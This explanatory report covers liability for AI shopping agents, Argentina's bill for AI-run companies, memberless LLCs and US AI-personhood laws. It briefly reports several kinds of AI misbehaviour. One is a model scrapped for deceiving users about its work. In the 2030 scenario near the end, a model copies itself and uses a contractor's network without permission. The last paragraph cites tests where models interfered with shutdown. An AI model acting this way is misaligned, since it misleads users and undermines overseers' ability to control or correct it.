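Neither the dot nor the shop sees the real card number, so a dot deceived by a fraudulent website cannot give it away. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026). Shops stay in charge of delivery and returns. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) promises that cards keep their existing protections "for eligible disputes", which would include a defective item.

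OpenAI first offered Wallet to American subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan. It opened Wallet to American users of the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

For now, the user is the last person to check a purchase. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to let their AI agents buy without asking, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, welcomes the change. She writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026) that an AI agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". But without that approval step, users would lose a chance to notice a mistake such as the wrong date on a plane ticket.

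### Buying through connected accounts

A dot may also be able to buy things without Wallet. Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in to websites with ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password, and many people keep a card saved in their shop accounts. A dot signed in to such an account could presumably order with the saved card, and Wallet's fingerprint check would not apply.

OpenAI updated its terms on the day it launched Wallet. Under its *Service terms*, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give a dot, and are "responsible for transactions made on your behalf". They must set appropriate limits, review what the dot does, monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider. The user therefore appoints and supervises the AI agent and, as far as OpenAI's terms go, pays for its mistakes.

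Supervising an AI agent is harder if it gives a false account of its work. In September, OpenAI scrapped its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). OpenAI launched dots on an earlier model that it considers much better aligned. Even so, the card statement is a safer record of a dot's purchases than the dot's own account.

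A user's permission does not oblige a shop to deal with an AI agent. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block AI agents from booking tickets and that Amazon already stops them from buying. In March 2026 a US federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had given the agent permission, but the court barred it because Amazon had not, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The case then went to an appeals court.

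Fraud filters may also decline or cancel purchases that the user approved. Suppose a dot books non-refundable flights, and the hotel's filter then rejects the payment for the room. The family has flights but nowhere to stay, and neither the airline nor the hotel has necessarily broken a promise.

### Google's protocol, step by step

Once users stop approving each purchase, shops and banks will need other evidence of what they wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which it announced in September 2025, is a set of common rules for producing that evidence. It uses mandates, the signed records of what a user has asked for or approved. The original version has three kinds. When the user is present, a purchase works like this:

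1. The user tells the AI agent what to buy, and the AI agent asks shops for offers.
2. The chosen shop draws up a cart mandate with the goods, the price and any refund conditions. The shop signs it, which commits the shop to those terms until the offer expires.
3. The firm that stores the user's card details supplies a payment token.
4. The user reviews the cart on a trusted screen that the AI agent does not control. After the user approves, a private key on the device signs the cart and the payment details together.
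5. The card network and the user's bank receive a payment mandate. It gives the amount and the shop, and discloses that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.
6. The firms handling the payment check the signatures before any money moves. The bank can still refuse, or ask the user for another security check.

A user who expects to be absent, perhaps because concert tickets go on sale at three in the morning, signs an intent mandate beforehand. The mandate can name approved shops and products, require that purchases be refundable and set an expiry date. It also contains a plain-language description of the request, which the AI agent writes and the user confirms. The AI agent can then accept a shop's signed cart without going back to the user. A shop that doubts whether its goods fit the description can require the user to return and approve the cart.

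| Mandate | Who signs it | Who checks it | What it helps to prove in a dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart | The shop, and then the user if present | The user and the firms handling the payment | The shop offered these goods on these terms, and the user accepted them |
| Intent | The user, in advance | The shop, before it accepts the order | The user authorised a purchase of this kind before the expiry date |
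| Payment | The user, through the device | The card network and the bank | The payment matches the cart, and the bank knew an AI agent was involved |

If Omar denies ordering the $900 fridge but his phone signed the cart, the bank has good evidence that he ordered it, or that somebody else had his phone and could unlock it. If the shop delivers a smaller model, its own signature is evidence against it. If Omar was asleep and his intent mandate set a $500 limit, anyone who compares the mandate with the cart can see that the AI agent exceeded it.

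### What a valid signature leaves open

These disputes are easy to resolve because each depends on whether two documents match. Wagman points out that a signature cannot prove that the AI agent read the user's preferences correctly, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives.

The intent mandate is particularly weak on the first of these, because the AI agent writes the description the user signs. Suppose a mother asks for a beach holiday "when the kids are off in February". The AI agent looks up the wrong school district and writes "13 to 15 February". She is busy and the dates look plausible, so she signs. Because her signature is genuine, anyone who reads the mandate later will think she chose those dates. Her original message would be better evidence of what she wanted, so whoever keeps the mandate should keep the message too.

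A clear instruction can also leave out something that matters. A business might tell an AI agent to reduce its transaction costs, and the agent might route a payment through an intermediary that gets the business into trouble with regulators. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) takes this example from a law firm's analysis. The agent did reduce the costs, so a mandate that recorded only that goal would show nothing wrong.

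Wagman would put more into the mandate: the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept, and conditions for stopping to ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." This would catch more mistakes, but few people will write out every preference before a weekend away, and a detailed mandate could help the seller. If a hotel's software can read that a family is willing to spend $5,000, the hotel has little reason to offer them a lower price. Wagman therefore wants shops and payment firms to be able to verify the relevant limits without seeing all the user's private instructions.

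### The $5,000 holiday under today's rules

In Wagman's main example, a user asks an AI agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counter-offer from the airline's AI agent that quietly drops the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every business supplied what the user's agent ordered.

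Suppose the user had given the right dates and asked for a hotel within walking distance of the beach. To keep the trip, the family pays the airline $600 to move the flights and $240 for the bags, and spends $160 on taxis to the beach. The hotel changes its dates for free, so the mistakes cost $1,000 in total.

The card company probably won't have to refund the family. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but somebody who has approved a payment with a fingerprint has authorised it. Cardholders can also dispute a charge when the goods never arrive or differ from what the seller agreed to supply, but the hotel is where its listing says it is. If the listing had promised a beach on the doorstep, the family would have a good case, based on the hotel's false description rather than the AI agent's poor judgment.

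The family would probably be no better off if a dot paid with a debit card saved in an airline account. Under the American rules on electronic payments, a consumer who gives somebody a card is generally liable for what that person spends, even beyond the agreed amount, until the consumer tells the bank to stop the payments. The rule was written for people, so a court would have to decide how it applies to software. The court could also treat the purchase as the consumer's own act, without comparing the software to a person.

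The airline has a signed order without bags, so it will say that it supplied what the customer bought. The family could reply that the airline's software misled them, much as Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt, but this is harder to argue if the new terms appeared in the offer. OpenAI's service terms make the user responsible for the transactions. The lawyers PYMNTS cites expect scrutiny of such terms where the firm disclaiming responsibility designed or controlled the AI agent. A court might refuse to enforce them in some circumstances, but few families would sue over $1,000.

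Acting quickly may help a user more than the law does. American rules have long let passengers cancel many flights without charge within 24 hours of booking, if they booked directly with the airline at least a week before departure. A user who reads the confirmation email that evening and cancels might lose nothing on the flights.

### Charging whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply

Wagman lists five parties who could bear the loss: the user, the provider of the AI model, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options and the payment provider. She notes that no rule determines which of them bears it when an AI agent stays within its spending authority but departs from what the user wanted. She suggests asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, an idea lawyers have long used in thinking about accidents.

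The model provider could probably have prevented the wrong-weekend booking most easily, because the user had given the dates and software can compare them with a booking for a fraction of a cent. The user could also have caught the error by reading the approval screen, but people who approve purchases every day soon stop reading closely. If the user had asked only for "a weekend in August", the user could have prevented the error more easily than the provider, because naming the date would have taken a few seconds.

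The airline could have prevented the problem with the bags by stating clearly that its new offer excluded them. Responsibility for the hotel depends on why the AI agent chose it. If a travel platform had listed the hotel first because the hotel paid for the position, the platform could have avoided the loss by ranking hotels according to the request. The payment firm could have done very little, because it saw an amount, a merchant and a valid token, none of which would show how far the hotel was from the sea.

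| Party | Pays under today's rules | Pays if the cheapest preventer is liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | $1,000 | nothing |
| Model provider | nothing | $600 for the flights |
| Merchant (the airline) | nothing | $240 for the bags |
| Platform that ranked the hotels | nothing | $160 for the taxis |
| Payment firm | nothing | nothing |

If one company supplied the model and ranked the hotels, it would owe $760.

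The rule looks fair on these facts, but it would be expensive to apply case by case. An expert who examined why a hotel came first in a list would charge far more than $160. Users would sometimes blame the AI agent for a choice they later regretted. A record of the original request would defeat many of these claims, but someone would still have to read it.

Wagman's comparison with chip cards suggests a cheaper way to assign losses. When card companies introduced chips, they made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, so nobody had to investigate who had been careless in each fraud. A similar rule for AI agents might make the provider pay if its approval screen left out the dates or the refund terms, and the user pay if the screen showed them clearly. This would put the $600 back on a user who had approved the wrong weekend without reading,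 so it is rougher than asking who was best placed to prevent the error. But both sides would know the rule in advance, and an insurer could price the risk. If one trip in 500 went wrong and each error lost $1,000, insurance would cost about $2 a trip before the insurer's own expenses.

Someone would have to impose such a rule. AI companies, payment firms and shopping platforms are now writing the technical standards, and Wagman expects the standards to handle identity and payments well but liability badly, because each company would rather another bore the loss. Payment firms already avoid judging disputes between buyers and sellers where they can. In Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service*, for instance, the company generally declines to judge these disputes and accepts no obligation to resolve them. Wagman doesn't list consumers among those writing the standards, so a legislature or regulator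 would probably have to settle their share of the loss.

### When the platform earns money from the seller

Everything so far applies to an AI agent that tries to serve the user but makes a mistake. A platform that earns money from sellers may have a reason to serve them instead. Constantin reports that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. According to Newsroom America, Meta plans to fund its rival AI agent, Muse, by taking a share of transactions.

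OpenAI could change its mind. When it launched an earlier checkout feature in 2025, The Decoder, in *OpenAI launches online shopping payment function for ChatGPT*, expected the company to take a cut of purchases. OpenAI shelved that feature in 2026. Its *Terms & policies* page lists terms for advertising tools and for the product information that merchants supply. OpenAI therefore deals with sellers as well as shoppers, though none of this is evidence that payments from sellers affect what dots recommend.

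The effect of a commission depends on how the platform charges it. Suppose a platform takes 2 per cent from every seller. It has no reason to prefer one $2,000 hotel to another, but it earns $100 if a family spends $5,000 and $70 if the family spends $3,500. It earns nothing if the AI agent suggests staying at home. If instead one $2,000 hotel pays 10 per cent and another pays 2 per cent, the platform earns $200 from the first and $40 from the second. A user who sees only the hotel the agent recommends cannot tell whether the extra $160 affected the choice, and every signature on the purchase would still be valid.

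Financial advice has a similar problem, because the firm recommending an investment may earn more from one product than another. Wagman notes that regulators responded by requiring firms to disclose conflicts and act in the customer's best interest. American investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. In 1963, the United States Supreme Court considered the case of an adviser who bought shares, recommended them to clients and then sold his own once the price rose. The court held that the law could compel him to disclose this, even without proof that he meant to harm his clients.

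American stockbrokers have a narrower duty. Since 2020 a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer has had to act in that customer's best interest and may not put the firm's interest first. The broker must disclose important conflicts, and the firm must have procedures to address them. The firm must also end certain incentives, such as contests that reward staff for selling a particular investment within a short period. Brokers can still earn commission. Britain had already gone further at the end of 2012, when it banned financial advisers from taking commission from the companies whose investment products they recommended to ordinary customers.

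Disclosure alone would probably do little for a shopper who asks an AI agent to order printer ink, because the shopper wants to avoid reading, whereas a client choosing a pension may read a page about fees. A ban on letting payments affect the ranking would suit shopping better, and an auditor could test compliance by giving the agent the same request many times while varying which seller pays. The ban would still permit a flat commission, which leaves some incentive to encourage spending. A rule as strict as the one for trustees in *Keech* would remove that incentive too, but unless users gave informed consent, it would also rule out free services funded by commission.

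### What California and the EU add

General liability law applies whatever the contracts provide. California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Air Canada had been sued in California under this law, it could not have defended itself by blaming its chatbot.

AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a claim. The injured person must still prove that the defendant breached a duty, or establish some other ground of liability. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. American courts are also generally reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss, unless the parties had a special relationship. AB 316 would therefore be of limited help to the family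 with the wrong flights. The law covers users of AI as well as developers, so a user whose dot harms a stranger cannot blame the dot either.

Developers may also become liable in other ways. PYMNTS describes a case in which a court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells recruitment software. The applicants argued that Workday's screening tool functioned as an agent of the employers who used it, so Workday could be directly liable along with those employers.

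The European Union's new Product Liability Directive looks more promising at first. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the damage. OpenAI extended dots to the European Economic Area on 2 December, a week before the deadline, so later versions seem more likely to fall under the new rules than the first.

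But the Directive does not cover purely financial loss, which its introductory text states should not by itself trigger liability. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. If a defective AI agent turned off the heating in January and the pipes burst, the homeowner could claim for the ruined floor. The family with the wrong flights could not claim their $1,000 under the Directive, because nothing they owned was damaged, and would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

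An AI agent that sends a user's coins to the wrong person has not destroyed property or data, since the coins still exist and the ledger is accurate. If the agent instead deletes the only copy of a private key, it has destroyed data. The user might then argue that the loss includes the value of the coins, but it is far from certain that a court would agree.

### The $250,000 tip

On 22 February 2026 an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it had, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. An OpenAI employee had built the bot, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes* (2026). It had been running for less than three days.

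A card payment of that size would have exceeded most people's credit limit, and with Wallet the owner would have seen the total before approving it. If the payment had gone through anyway, he could have asked his bank to dispute the amount through an established procedure, and the card network could have taken the money back through the recipient's bank. He might still have lost the dispute, because a bank could reasonably have treated his bot's instruction as authorised.

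No bank can reverse a blockchain transfer once the network has recorded it. If a buying agent sends coins to a stranger by mistake, the owner has to find out who the stranger is before asking for the coins back or trying to sue. Many legal systems require people to repay money they receive by mistake, though someone who has innocently spent it may have a defence. The owner might also face the difficulty that arose in *Quoine*, because he did not make the transfer himself and the stranger could dispute whether he had made any mistake.

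The loss fell on the person who had built the bot, which seems fair. It would have been more serious if he had been managing other people's savings. Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull now offer AI trading agents to ordinary customers, and Finder found that all five put the risk of a bad decision on the customer. The scheme that insures American brokerage accounts replaces assets that go missing when a brokerage fails, but it does not cover unwise trades.

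Robinhood at least limits the customer's losses. It requires a separate account for the AI agent, notifies the customer of each trade and can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. A customer who puts $2,000 into that account and does not let the agent borrow can lose at most $2,000. Lobstar Wilde's builder had no such limit, because the bot could spend everything in its wallet.

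## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

A separate trading account limits how much of a customer's money an AI agent can lose, and a company can limit what outsiders may claim from the people behind it. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent the Argentine Congress a bill that would let software run such a company. According to Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, the bill would replace the companies law in force since 1972. It would also move much of the paperwork online. According to El Cronista, the present law requires a company to have members, who must be human beings or legal persons represented by human beings.

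The new entities soon became known as "non-human corporations". The bill requires more people than that name suggests, although most of them risk very little.

### What the articles create

Press reports often run together two kinds of company. An automated company (*sociedad automatizada*) hands operating tasks or management decisions to AI or other algorithms, and it may have no employees. A decentralised company is modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, a group that writes its rules into code on a shared ledger and gives its members digital tokens in place of shares. Articles 258 to 265 deal with the decentralised company. Setting one up would work roughly like this:

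1. A promoter, the person who organises the founding, signs the founding document. A notarised document will do, and so will a private one with a sufficiently secure electronic signature (article 6).
2. The document names the promoter and explains how the code will stop anyone from acquiring tokens before the company has identified them (article 261).
3. The Public Registry records the document and opens a digital file on the company (article 7).
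4. The company elects one or more administrators, who must be human, and registers their names (article 260).

The code can carry out transactions by itself once it is running. The company must keep digital books that the public can verify and that let someone reconstruct its finances at any later date.

The company is a legal person and owns its assets, while the AI system owns nothing. If the system harms somebody, the victim claims against the company's assets, just as a supplier with an unpaid invoice would.

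### How far humans can be left out

Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, writes that human shareholders would be optional and that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders at all. This is hard to reconcile with article 261, which requires a decentralised company to identify token holders before they acquire anything, because an AI agent has no legal identity to check. Another company could presumably hold all the tokens, so the direct owners might include no humans, but that company would normally have owners of its own.

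Stanciuc reports that the company also needs a human legal representative to bind it to any act that requires a person's signature. The code could pay for computing every hour without help, but the representative would have to sign before a notary to sell an office.

The newspaper iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports instead that the original draft let companies use AI for management decisions without specifying that any human had to be responsible. Article 260 contradicts this for the decentralised company. The newspaper report doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of company, and its description fits the automated company better. So the popular claim seems to be wrong about the decentralised company, which sounds more autonomous, and closer to the truth about the automated company.

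Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the companies regulator, said in Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) that the media coverage went further than the bill.

### How long the promoter is liable

Stanciuc adds that the promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter is liable, together with the company, for what is done while the company is being formed. This safeguard ends once the Registry has properly registered the company, because the company then takes over those obligations and the promoter no longer owes them to outsiders.

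Suppose Marta is the promoter of a decentralised company that will trade tokens. In March she signs a $40,000 contract for computing, and in May the Registry registers the company. If the bill is unpaid in April, the supplier can claim all $40,000 from Marta. From May it can claim only from the company, even if the company has almost no money. In July a fault in the code costs customers $2 million when the company has $100,000. The customers share the $100,000, or five cents for every dollar they lost, and Marta owes them nothing as promoter.

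Customers might instead try to hold the administrator liable. Under the bill, an administrator answers for harm caused by deliberate wrongdoing, by abuse of his powers, or by a breach of the law, the company's rules or the instructions he was given. The bill does not list simple inattention. A customer would have to argue that an administrator who never looked at what the code was doing had broken a legal duty of care, and the administrator would reply that the company's own rules left trading to the code.

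The bill is less clear about what happens when an administrator leaves. If he resigns or dies, the Registry must record the end of his term. Article 265's special grounds for dissolving a decentralised company are technical, such as the code becoming permanently impossible to run or being changed so that it can no longer identify members. They do not include the death of the only administrator, so the company would presumably continue to exist, and its code could go on trading while nobody had authority to sign for it. The members could elect a successor if they had kept a way of voting and had not left every decision to the code.

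New Zealand's rule for the Whanganui keeps office-holders in place until somebody replaces them. That would help if an administrator resigned, but not if the administrator died. A safer rule would make the code stop taking new business if the Registry showed no administrator for, say, 30 days.

In the meantime, regulators could ask how the company's technology works, though they would need a court order to see parts of the code that are trade secrets. If the company had to register with Argentina's financial intelligence unit, as many crypto businesses would, it would have to make one of its representatives responsible for compliance.

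### The government's case

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill in the Senate on 24 June. He said he saw no reason to think companies run by AI would be less safe than others (Ybarra 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, expects these companies to become very important and to create new kinds of business.

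Supporters also want to attract founders from abroad. Beato (2026), in *Para jugar el Mundial Tech, necesitamos reglas de juego*, argues that a modern companies law and a stable economy could make Argentina a regional technology hub, but admits that parts of the draft still need work. Diario Panorama's opinion piece *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026) makes a similar case about investment in the digital economy. The argument is plausible because founders can often choose where to register, but it depends on foreign banks and customers being willing to deal with such companies, and they may be wary of a company that no one seems to run. Abel (2026), in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*, doubts that there is much business in the idea and sees mainly a fascination with technology among some very rich people and political leaders.

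Vítolo's better argument for legal personality is that it would make AI easier to regulate. At present, a person who loses money to an AI agent with an anonymous wallet may have nobody to sue. A registered company at least has a name, a file and some property. Similar reasoning underlies the arrest of ships. However, the founders of an AI-run company could leave it with $500 and register another one the next week.

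### Harari and the Argentine critics

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, is the bill's best-known opponent. He and Milei argued in public in June over whether AI agents should have legal personality. Harari had already said in a speech at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that companies, Indian gods and New Zealand rivers are all legal persons, but that this has been something of a fiction until now because human executives or trustees made the decisions. He said an AI can make the decisions itself, and could manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a company without human executives or shareholders. He also asked what other countries would do if one country recognised such companies and they then tried to operate abroad.

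The bill does not make an AI a legal person, and article 260 puts human beings in charge of the decentralised company. This answers a critic who thinks the law would let a chatbot own a bank, but it is a weaker answer to Harari, who is worried about who actually decides. If an administrator signs whatever the software produces, the AI controls the company even though a human is formally in charge. The dispute therefore depends largely on what the administrator can do and has reason to do, which the bill leaves rather open.

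Most legal systems recognise companies formed abroad without examining how they make decisions. So a supplier in Uruguay might sign a contract with an Argentine company and learn only after a default that no human at the company had considered the deal.

Among Argentine critics, Tomeo (2026) warns in *Milei vs. Harari* that innovation should not be an excuse to weaken principles that have worked for decades. Company law gives owners limited liability and in return expects identifiable directors to act with care. An automated company with no responsible human would keep the limited liability without having such directors. Ricardo Nissen, another former head of the regulator, clashed with Bullrich over the bill in a Senate committee in August. Perfil's *Fuerte cruce entre Patricia Bullrich y Ricardo Nissen* (2026) took its headline from the charge that the reform was meant to give more money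 to people who already had it.

According to Muñoz, the doubts raised in June concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill addresses money laundering best, since it requires token holders to be identified and, in some cases, a compliance officer to be appointed. The worry about jobs seems misplaced, because an ordinary company can already replace its staff with software. Liability is the serious objection. Sturzenegger may be right that an AI-run company will cause no more harm than others, but the victims of an ordinary company can sometimes sue a careless director as well as the company.

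### The August retreat

On 19 August Bullrich told the committee that the governing party and some other blocs were considering a change to make responsibility for automated companies much firmer. "Physical" people would answer for the companies, so that responsibility would not vanish if one caused a disaster. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also describes the automated company as the main subject of the changes.

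Bullrich promised control that was "concrete, physical, human", but she also said that the management body should include at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems. According to iProfesional, either a human or a legal person could take responsibility. A legal person can be a company with no assets, whose own director might be another company. A victim would then be able to identify the responsible party but not collect damages from anyone. Britain faced a milder version of this problem with companies that had only other companies as directors, and since 2008 it has required every company to have at least one human director.

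A separate bill in the lower house, *RÉGIMEN DE MODERNIZACIÓN SOCIETARIA, JURISDICCIÓN ÁGIL Y RESPONSABILIDAD HUMANA (SIMOSO)*, is stricter. It would also allow automated and decentralised companies, but every company would need an identifiable human who lives in Argentina. This requirement would prevent a chain of shell companies and give Argentine courts a person within their jurisdiction.

The government's bill has moved slowly. When Bullrich announced the change, the wording was still unsettled and the full Senate was not due to consider the bill before the second week of September. On 1 September, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Patricia Bullrich encuentra obstáculos en el Senado para impulsar las iniciativas* that the government's programme was meeting resistance there. Milei then called an extra session of Congress from 1 to 31 December to consider 11 bills. iProfesional's *Milei convocó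 a extraordinarias* (2026) gives most prominence to the 2027 budget and an electoral reform. In such a session, Congress may take up only subjects the president has listed. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the company bill by early December, so the 1972 law remains in force and nobody can yet register either kind of company.

### A representative or a name on a form

If the bill passes with Bullrich's change, some people will probably make a living as the responsible human for companies they know little about. This already happens with ordinary companies. In 1999 an English court banned a resident of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, from acting as a director. He had been a director of more than a thousand companies, clearly too many for him to supervise.

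Suppose a professional representative in Buenos Aires signs for 500 AI-run companies and charges each $2,000 a year, earning $1 million. If she works 2,000 hours a year, she can give each company four hours. Its software may make thousands of trades in that time. If she is liable only for deliberate wrongdoing and breaches of the rules, she has little reason to spend even those four hours, because she is safer not knowing what the companies do.

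Suppose the representative must pay whatever a company leaves unpaid, and that each year one company in a hundred leaves $500,000 unpaid. Her expected loss is $5,000 a year per company, more than twice her fee. She would have to charge more, turn away riskier clients or start checking what the software does, and any of these would be an improvement. But the rule would also attract representatives with no money to lose. Someone with no savings could sign for 500 companies and go bankrupt when one failed, so the law would also need to require insurance or a deposit.

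A representative with good incentives can receive a court order, but she can't carry it out unless she can stop the software or move the company's coins. Article 260 requires the administrators to be human, but it does not in itself give them a private key or an off switch. Andy Ayrey has only an informal role at Truth Terminal, yet he has more control than a representative without those powers, because he approves everything before it appears on the account.

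A representative without control would still give claimants somewhere to send legal papers and regulators someone to summon. That helps in a $3,000 dispute with a solvent company, but it does little for the customers who lost $2 million in July, who needed someone to have noticed the fault or set money aside. Solum imagined people eventually doing without a trustee who only signed papers, which makes sense because they would be paying a fee for a signature that everyone knew meant nothing.

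### Bayern's company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, thinks that American law may already allow what Argentina is debating. He made the argument in a 2014 essay, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a common American business form whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. Bayern's method has four steps:

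1. A founder creates an LLC and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program, and any money it needs, to the LLC.
4. She resigns as a member and nobody replaces her.

The LLC is still a legal person, so it can own a wallet, make contracts and sue. Its agreement makes the program's output the company's decision, so in practice the program controls a company that has legal rights, even though the program has none of its own.

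One obstacle is that, under a model statute many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern points out that this rule is not among those the statute bars an operating agreement from changing, so the founder could use the agreement to override it. Bayern later suggested an alternative in which two LLCs each become the other's only member, so that both have a member and no human owns either.

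Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, rejected the argument in a 2018 article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. One good reason to doubt it is that the model statute defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is odd for one to go on governing a company that has none. Another is that the 90 days are evidently meant to give a dead owner's family time to find a successor, and a judge might well refuse to read them as permission for a company to go on forever without members. Bayern can answer that LLC statutes put great weight on freedom of contract, and that courts usually apply the words as written. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted his reading but considered it dangerous, because criminals could use such companies. No American court appears to have decided the point.

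Even if Bayern is right about the statute, the company he describes would need some human help. It must keep a registered agent to receive legal papers, and the state can dissolve it if it fails to file reports or pay fees. American banks must generally identify a human who controls a company before they open an account for it. A program could hire a firm to handle the filings, and could hold cryptocurrency instead of opening a bank account.

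Holding such a company to account would be harder than keeping it registered. The model statute lets a member ask a court to dissolve an LLC whose business is unlawful, but a memberless LLC has no member to do so, so the state would have to act. American courts can sometimes make owners pay if they deliberately left a company without enough money to meet its debts, but a memberless LLC has no owners. A victim could still sue the founder for her own carelessness, such as releasing a program she knew to be faulty, if the victim could find her and prove it.

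Bayern's company has fewer humans than Argentina's decentralised one, which needs a registered administrator and identified token holders. But with either company, someone with a large claim could win a judgment that the company has no money left to pay.

### American laws against AI personhood

By contrast, several American states have passed laws to stop AI from becoming a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids any government body, including a court, to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. The ban also covers animals, plants, land and bodies of water, so it would rule out a Utah version of the Whanganui Act. Idaho's law also covers animals and parts of the environment.

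Both laws are very short and do not cover who owns the coins in an AI agent's wallet or who pays if the agent causes harm, so those questions fall to ordinary law. A separate Utah statute, also from 2024, helps consumers a little. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection rules cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the misleading statement, which is roughly what Air Canada argued about its chatbot.

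Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, is much more detailed. It would declare AI systems to be non-sentient and bar them from owning property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI system produced or managed would belong to the humans or organisations responsible for it. An AI system could not serve as a director, officer or manager of a company. The owner or user would be responsible for harm the system caused, and a developer could be liable for a defective design. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if it has not passed by the end of December 2026, when the legislature's two-year term closes.

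| State | Status | Can an AI system own property? | Who is liable for harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | In force since 2022 | Not as a legal person | Left to ordinary law |
| Utah | In force since 2024 | Not as a legal person | Left to ordinary law, but businesses cannot blame AI in some consumer cases |
| Ohio | Bill, apparently not passed | Expressly forbidden | The owner or user, and sometimes the developer |

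The Idaho and Utah laws would probably not prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the LLC is the legal person and the program is only its property. For the same reason, a Utah court could deal with an automated company registered in Argentina without recognising any AI as a person.

Ohio's ban on AI managers comes closer to addressing the problem. But Bayern's founder writes an agreement that obliges the company to follow the program's output, without appointing the program to any office, and a judge would have to decide whether this amounts to appointing it. The rule that the owner must pay would not help much either, because the program's owner is the LLC, which may have no money.

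## The algorithmic corporation and the problem of agents without owners

Bayern's memberless company would have no human owner, leaving a program in charge of its assets. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AI would also run but identifiable humans would have to own. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Victims of an AI agent's mistake would have a defendant to sue, though not necessarily one that can pay. The proposal would also do little about AI agents that remain unregistered.

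### Working out which AI agent did it

The paper begins with a story set in 2030, in which a householder lets an AI model speed up his home internet. The model starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source AI agents to test nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door because his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the open-source AI agents no longer exist, and the logs list a version of the model that nobody claims.

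Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean a link between an act and the human behind it. With that link, investigators could trace the intrusion to a particular user or firm and ask whether they had been careless. Banks collect similar information when they check who is opening an account. Few people will provide the link unless the law requires it, because anyone who uses AI agents risks being sued over what the agents do. Even an honest user is a little safer if nobody can trace the agents back to them.

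"Thick" identity means distinguishing AI agents as lasting units, each with fairly consistent goals, so that a court can penalise the one that caused the harm. The paper explains the need for this with the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It would be strange if the law could hold only Walmart liable, because the employee could have prevented the deaths most easily. Similarly, a careful person can choose a good AI agent and give it sensible instructions, but can't check every decision it makes without losing the benefit of using it.

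A penalty works only if it falls on the right agent or group of agents. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change how Betty behaves. If both are content as long as one of them prospers, Anna will willingly confess to whatever Betty did, so a court has to punish both. AI agents could fit either description. Seventeen copies of an agent with the same instructions might act as one, while two copies told to book different flights might compete for the same money.

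Some evidence suggests that whether a model has other copies affects how it behaves. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Those models did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy.

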